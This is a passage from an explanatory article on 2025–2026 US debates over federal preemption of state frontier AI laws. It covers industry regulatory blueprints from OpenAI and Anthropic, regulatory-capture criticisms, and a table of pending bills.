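The first big attempt to block state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, offered states almost nothing in return. The House passed it in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to replace them.

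A president can't cancel state laws simply by signing an order, so MeriTalk went too far when it wrote that the order "preempted state AI legislation". SB 53 took effect as planned a few weeks after the order. The order did encourage federal bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, soon released a draft of nearly 300 pages that would preempt state laws.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years. A safety group said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal".

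A temporary ceiling is better than a permanent one, but three years is a long time in this field. SB 27 would have the state review its limits every quarter, or twelve times in the same period.

Rozen reports that the Senate draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon. This preemption could apply to SB 53 itself. If a company promised a biology test and skipped it, California might no longer be able to fine it, and the public would have to rely on the Commerce Department to act.

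The critics were therefore right that federal lawmakers would try to override the states. But the Senate's proposal would be considerably stronger than SB 53, because it would impose a duty of care and let federal officials block models. Replacing state laws with these rules could be worthwhile if federal officials enforced them. If they didn't, the states that wanted to enforce their own rules would have lost the authority to do so.

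### What the companies ask for

In June 2026, OpenAI took a position close to what the critics had predicted. In a blueprint for a federal law, it proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt what SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have in common and then bar states from regulating "the same frontier safety risks".

The blueprint would also require more than SB 53 does. Large developers would have to hire outside auditors every year, and the federal testing center, CAISI, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. But Khan, who analysed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that CAISI couldn't block a release. If it didn't finish by a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the capacity to finish its evaluations on time.

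Khan's most worrying objection is that Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests and definitions the blueprint relies on. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. If preemption came first, the country could spend years with neither the state laws nor a working replacement. Congress could shorten the gap by copying SB 53's definitions and penalties, or avoid it by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was ready.

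OpenAI wasn't opposed to every stronger state law, since by August it wanted California to strengthen SB 53.

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed giving the federal government much more power. It called for a testing system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration runs for aircraft. According to Khan, the proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing.

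Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Mowshowitz, defending AB 1 and SB 27, gives the usual reply that the serious restrictions apply only to frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage.

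This reply works well for SB 27, because if the law slowed only the five fastest labs, the sixth could catch up. It is weaker for a test that every new frontier developer must pass. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach just as it tried to enter the frontier. A waiting period for all companies could also protect whichever one was ahead.

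The charge seems most convincing against preemption, which would free companies from stricter state rules immediately, while the federal duties they accepted in exchange might take years to work. It seems least convincing against a government power to block models, since Anthropic would be one of the first companies to suffer from it. Amodei might still hope to benefit from the whole package, but that wouldn't show that the individual rules were bad.

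### Where the bills stand

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, and California's legislature had only just received its new bills.

| Proposal | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | No published text by mid-September; talks at a standstill by September 29 |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released November 19; sponsors still writing the text |
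| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Blackburn's bill | Draft |
| Cantwell's framework | Outline, October 2026 |
| House liability bill | Draft, October 2026 |
| California AB 1, SB 11, SB 13 and SB 27 | Introduced December 7; awaiting consideration |

The federal bills have very little time, because any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and need to be reintroduced. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress. California's session begins in earnest on January 4 and runs through 2028.

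Newsom will have left office by the time the legislature votes on SB 27. Focal News reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports new AI rules, but that support doesn't commit him to a cap on computing power. The last two governors to receive a strong frontier AI bill vetoed it or had it rewritten.
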